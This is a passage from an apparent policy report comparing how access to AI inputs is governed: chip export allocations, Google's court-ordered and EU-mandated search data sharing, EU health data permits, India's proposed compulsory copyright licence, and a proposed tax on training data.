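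US export rules are exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. The January 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication, and the November rule took effect four days after the Bureau of Industry and Security first made it public. The bureau could have changed the Framework's figures just as quickly, which weakens the argument that a formula is harder to revise. Case-by-case policy can also change for reasons that buyers cannot foresee. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A buyer that followed only the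 licensing agency might therefore not have anticipated it.

A future framework could keep the formula for small and medium orders and negotiate only the largest ones, where security arrangements differ most. It could also base allocations on a measurement, so that the bureau would not have to forecast three years ahead. If the aim is to keep approved foreign companies a year behind the frontier, the bureau could set each year's allocation at the size of the largest cluster known to have been running 12 months earlier. If the Indiana campus were the measure, the allocation for the end of 2026 would have been about 500,000 H100-equivalents instead of 269,700. An allocation set this way would also stop growing if the frontier did.

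## Granting access to data: snapshots, permits and compulsory licences

Threatening to cut off future access works less well for data than for chips. An export office can refuse a buyer's next shipment of chips, but a developer who loses access to data may keep a copy of the records and a model trained on them.

Data is easier to share than compute in that any number of developers can use the same records at once. This is why South Korea could buy one shared collection for all its teams. But data goes out of date, and a year-old record of people's searches contains nothing about this year's news or products.

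The amount of data in a grant matters less than the dates it covers, the purposes it may serve and how long the holder may keep it. A holder may ask to expand a grant with newer records, more detail about each person, a longer retention period or a second purpose, and each request raises different objections. Some of the six designs for compute grants are easy to apply to data, such as releasing it in stages after reviews. Giving each holder a share of a pool makes little sense, because one holder's use of data doesn't reduce what is available to others.

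### A one-time copy of Google's index

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. Exclusive contracts with phone makers and browser developers had brought Google far more searches than its rivals received, and it used the records of those searches to improve its results. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025) orders Google to share some of this data with approved competitors, including AI companies whose chatbots answer general questions. Google may charge only the marginal cost of supplying the data.

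Competitors get data about Google's index, the database of web pages that it searches. For each page, this includes the address, the dates Google first saw and last visited it, and a spam score. Competitors also get the records of people's searches that Google used to build two of its search models, GLUE and RankEmbed, but not Google's algorithms.

Google has to supply the index data only once, within 30 days of a competitor's certification. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, quotes Mehta's earlier reasoning that competitors could use a "one-time snapshot" to develop their own index. The institute objects that a list of addresses saves them little, because the main expense is deciding which pages to visit and then visiting them. Mehta left out the popularity and freshness signals that would help them choose. A commentary in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that rivals could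 replicate the index data themselves. If so, a single copy gives a newcomer a quicker start but does little to keep its index up to date.

Google must release the user data at least twice. Mehta will set the final number after consulting the plaintiffs and a technical committee of five experts. His decision will depend partly on how useful the data remains after Google applies privacy protections. The judgment runs for six years from February 2026. If Google made only two releases, in 2027 and 2030, a competitor's newest records would be three years old by the time the second arrived.

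Competitors may use the data only to serve people through a search engine, search advertising or an AI product of the kind described. They may not sell or share it without permission. They must also requalify every year by showing that they still meet the security standards and plan to compete. The plaintiffs called annual requalification red tape and preferred to audit companies they suspected. Mehta sided with Google, reasoning in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that by the time anyone has cause for an audit, the misuse has probably already happened. But the judgment does not specify what a company that fails to requalify must do with the records it already holds. The plaintiffs and the technical committee could require deletion in the licence template they have to write.

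Mehta also allowed approved competitors to buy search results from Google for five years and show them to their own users. A competitor may do this for up to 40 per cent of its US queries in the first year. The percentage then declines, so that the competitor has to build its own search engine. Mehta left the rate of decline to be decided later. Suppose the limit falls by eight percentage points a year while a competitor's US queries double annually from one billion. It could use Google's results for 400 million queries in the first year, 640 million in the second and 1.28 billion in each of the last two years. By the fifth year, the limit would be only 8 per cent of the competitor's queries, but that would be more than three times as many queries as in the first year.

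Both sides appealed. In January 2026 Google asked Mehta to postpone the data sharing, arguing that it could not recover its trade secrets if it later won, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). The Justice Department and a group of states, which had wanted tougher remedies including a sale of Google's Chrome browser, appealed in February, as Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported. In May Mehta refused the postponement because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet judge the harm, but he left Google free to ask again (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) quotes the order). The two sides then asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For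 Search Appeal*. Google also complains that the enforcers' detailed proposals go beyond what Mehta ordered, as Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports.

Google has a good point that a court cannot undo what a competitor has learned from a dataset. Compute is easier to recover, because a computing centre that loses in court can close an account and give the remaining hours to someone else. Releasing a small sample of the data first would give the judges some evidence of the harm before the full release.

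### A continuing supply in Europe

The European Union has ordered a continuing supply of search data. Under the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest online platforms, Google has had to offer anonymised search data to rival search engines since March 2024. Its first offer attracted one licensee, which bought only a small sample, according to PPC Land, a trade publication that reviewed most of the European Commission's reasoning. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the past 13 months. This removed 90 to 100 per cent of unique queries, including the rare ones that small search engines hardly ever see.

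The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google must supply, and adopted its decision on 16 July. Google must start sharing under the new terms in January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The table compares the two European schemes with the American releases of user data.

| | US user data | Google's first European offer | EU decision of July 2026 |
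|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | At least twice | Every quarter | Daily batches |
| Age on delivery | Depends on release dates | 4.5 months on average | At least 7 days |
| Length of access | Until the judgment expires | Up to 3 years | Up to 5 years per recipient |
| Retention | No limit in the judgment | 1 year | 13 months |
| Price | Marginal cost | €1.50 to €9 per thousand queries | Cost of sharing plus a capped return |

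Under the July decision, a recipient search engine's collection grows for 13 months and then stays roughly the same size, because the recipient must erase old records as new ones arrive each day. It never builds up a five-year archive, but its newest records may be only a week old. Google must keep offering the data for as long as the act covers its search engine, but each recipient has a five-year limit, which is meant to make it develop its own technology. Google wanted a limit of three years, and the Commission may revisit the limit if five proves too short.

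Google also tried to exclude AI chatbots, arguing that they are not search engines. The European Commission decided that a chatbot qualifies if it can search the web, because its search component crawls, indexes and ranks pages as an ordinary search engine does. However, the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lets recipients use the data only to improve their search services. A chatbot company may use it to improve how its chatbot finds current web pages for its answers, but not to train the general-purpose model that writes the answers.

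The American licence is looser. Mehta reads it as allowing any use of the shared data that helps to build a competitive product in the relevant markets, including improving algorithms, though he agreed that competitors should not train language models on the search results they buy from Google. A company that receives data in both places will therefore need to keep the European records separate.

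The European purpose limit will be hard to audit in borderline cases. Suppose a chatbot company trains a ranking model on Google's data, as the decision allows, and then uses that model to choose documents for training its main model. No search records would leave the protected system, but the main model would still benefit from them. The Commission could prevent disputes about such cases by listing forbidden uses of models trained on the records, as well as of the records themselves.

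To qualify, a search engine needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have operated there for two years or, if it is younger, have raised more than €50 million. The Commission concedes that these thresholds will exclude some genuine newcomers. A start-up with no users therefore cannot get the data that might help it attract them, although it may be able to buy better search results from larger companies that receive the data.

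Price is another way to control growth. Google first offered to charge large companies more per query than small ones, up to about €9.9 million for one quarter's full data, and argued that the price should reflect the data's value. The Commission instead based the price on the cost of preparing and sending the data, plus a return on the capital required. Recipients split the common costs, so a programme with ten recipients can charge each one less than a programme with two. Very large companies may have to pay an extra margin.

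### Protecting the people in the records

The Commission's method keeps more rare queries because it tests the parts of each query separately. Google must split each query into words, names, addresses and similar items, and release it only if more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each item. A query such as "mango rash Lisbon pharmacy" could pass even if only one person had ever typed it. The test removes 10 to 20 per cent of unique queries. Google must also delete account details and exact times, drop unusually long queries, and put each user in a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, language and type of device. It may link no more than three queries from the same person.

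The main danger is that a recipient could link many queries to one person. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search logs after replacing each user's name with a number. Because each user's number was the same for every search, outsiders could combine one user's searches about health, relationships and local businesses into a revealing profile.

Google said that its security team needed less than two hours to identify people in data prepared under the Commission's draft rules. The Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers over at least two months, ignored the contractual safeguards and picked worst cases. Google's analysis found around 2,400 queries containing a name and an exact address in a week of European data, before applying the 50-user test. The Commission calls that exceedingly rare. At that rate there would be about 125,000 such queries a year, so the privacy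 risk depends heavily on how many the test removes.

The Commission's outside experts tried to work out which queries came from the same person. In groups of 1,000 queries, their chance of correctly linking queries on similar topics was as low as 10 per cent, and for unrelated queries they did little better than guessing. Google objected that they concentrated on English and on queries made on the same day, which is a fair criticism because recipients will hold 13 months of records in many languages. The experts had also reported a success rate of 20 per cent for very similar queries when the correct figure was about 50 per cent, which the Commission describes as a clerical error.

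Google has an obvious interest in sharing less, and it confirmed to the Commission that it had paid several respondents to the public consultation, but this does not show whether the method is safe. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) recommends treating privacy as a binding limit and giving access in stages as the number of recipients grows. Staged access would suit this scheme well. The Commission will review its measures every two years and can reopen them sooner if the facts change, but stricter rules would protect only data delivered afterwards. Starting with a small group of recipients would limit the number of copies made before then.

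Google announced on 29 September that it had appealed to the EU's General Court. It claims that the order lacks "sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). The appeal does not by itself suspend the January deadline, and Google risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual global revenue if it does not comply with the act.

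### Health data permits

The European Health Data Space regulation (2025/327) will create a permit for using patients' records in research and product development. Its main rules on these uses apply from 26 March 2029, and those for genetic and some other data from March 2031. An authority in each member state will issue permits that specify the data, the purpose, the authorised users and the end date. Scientific research is a permitted purpose and includes training and testing AI systems. Nobody may use the records for advertising or to set a patient's insurance premium.

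A permit may last as long as its purpose requires, up to ten years, and the authority may extend it once by up to ten more. The holder works on the records inside a secure computer system and may download only non-personal results. The records must be deleted from that system within six months of the permit's expiry.

Suppose a start-up applies in 2030 for the hospital records of 500,000 patients from 2020 to 2029. It wants five years to train a model that predicts which heart-failure patients will return to hospital. The authority normally has three months to decide, the hospitals have three months to hand over the records, and the authority has two more months to prepare them. The start-up might therefore begin work eight months after applying.

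In 2032 the start-up asks for the records from 2030 and 2031, and for permission to train a second model that detects kidney disease. The authority has already approved the purpose that the newer records serve, so it mainly has to check that the start-up needs them. The kidney model requires a new justification. It may need laboratory results that the heart model did not, and it may have no use for other details in the original records. The authority could approve the newer records and refuse permission for the kidney model.

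Patients can opt out at any time, but this does not affect permits already issued. If 25,000 of the original patients opted out between 2030 and 2032, the start-up could keep using their records for the heart model until the first permit ended, but a new permit for the kidney model would have to exclude those records. Amending the old permit to cover the kidney model might let the start-up use records from people who had since opted out. A new permit is therefore the safer way to add a purpose, while an amendment is enough to add newer records of patients who have not opted out.

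If the start-up trained the kidney model without permission, the authority could revoke its permit and exclude it from health data for up to five years. Even the permitted heart model might have to stay in the secure system. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Before training, the start-up should therefore agree with the authority on how to test whether the model can leave the system.

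### A compulsory licence for copyright works

In December 2025 a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence for training AI. Developers could train on any copyright work they had lawful access to, and authors and publishers could not refuse. In return, a developer would pay a percentage of its revenue from the resulting AI system. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, which the courts could review, and a central body would collect and distribute the money.

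Such a licence would cover new works as soon as they appeared and developers gained lawful access to them, with no new application. The price would rise with the developer's sales. At an assumed rate of 1 per cent, a developer with $100 million of revenue would pay $1 million, and one with $300 million would pay $3 million, even if both had used the same works. This would help start-ups, which would pay little until they had customers, but it would also let a well-funded laboratory with no product train on everything it could lawfully read and potentially pay nothing for years.

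The licence would spare small authors from negotiating with large companies, but it would also take away their right to refuse, which is often their only bargaining power. If the initial rate were too low, they would depend on the government's committee or the courts to raise it. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented from the proposal because it preferred an exception that would let developers mine text and data without a compulsory royalty.

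### Settlements and private contracts

A payment to settle a copyright claim can look like a licence fee but give no entitlement to future use. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works, to authors and publishers because it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement compensates only for past conduct, requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and does not license the books for future training.

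A contract can allow the price of data to change over time. When the discussion site Reddit prepared to sell shares in 2024, it disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, each lasting two to three years. Reddit can ask for more money at each renewal as people write new posts, but a developer that declines to renew keeps the models it trained on the old posts. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Reddit wanted a price that would rise as its posts became more important to AI answers.

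Suppose a publisher offers its archive for either $1 million a year or one cent for each chatbot answer that uses an article. The per-answer price would bring in $500,000 at 50 million answers a year and $3 million at 300 million. The developer would pay little if demand for the material were low, and the publisher would earn more if demand grew. But the publisher would need a reliable count from the developer. Charging by use also works much better for articles that a chatbot looks up than for those in its training data, because it is very hard to measure how much one article contributed to a trained model.

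### A tax on training data

Sammet and Wale propose a tax on training large models, based partly on the volume of data. Unlike the other schemes, it would not give anyone access to data. Its aim is to slow progress towards AI with general abilities while leaving narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging, almost untaxed. In its simplest form, the tax is

T = c × P × D

where P is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of bytes of new training data, and c is a rate that depends on the type of data. For a tax of $1 billion on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, c would be about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars per parameter per byte. A threshold would exempt small models, and officials would keep adjusting both the threshold and the rate.

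Training compute is also roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so this would be close to a tax on compute. But bytes are easier to manipulate than FLOP. The 45 terabytes in the example is the amount of web text OpenAI reported for its 2020 model GPT-3 before filtering. Filtering left about 570 gigabytes, which would cut the tax to about $13 million. The tax would also reward developers for finding better data, which accounted for most of the efficiency gains in Patel and Han's experiments. A constant tax rate would therefore discourage capable models less each year.

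### When a data grant should expand

Google's first European offer is evidence for developers who want broader access, because its privacy rules made the data so incomplete that almost nobody bought it. Small companies also have the most to gain from rare searches and unusual patient records, because they are the least able to collect their own.

But each new holder of the data is another place it can leak from, and the people in the records bear that risk. Somebody who searched for a symptom did not agree to let a rival search engine study the query. An opt-out protects only those who know about it and use it before a permit is issued. Authors also lose much of their bargaining power once a model has been trained on their work.

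These objections are weaker for newer records than for new purposes. A grantor that has approved the purpose and the safeguards can supply each year's records automatically, provided it removes people who have opted out and the holder deletes the oldest records. A second purpose, or more detail about each person, should require a new application. For copyright works, a contract could require a further payment for each new model the developer trains on them, so that the author still has something to negotiate after the first model.
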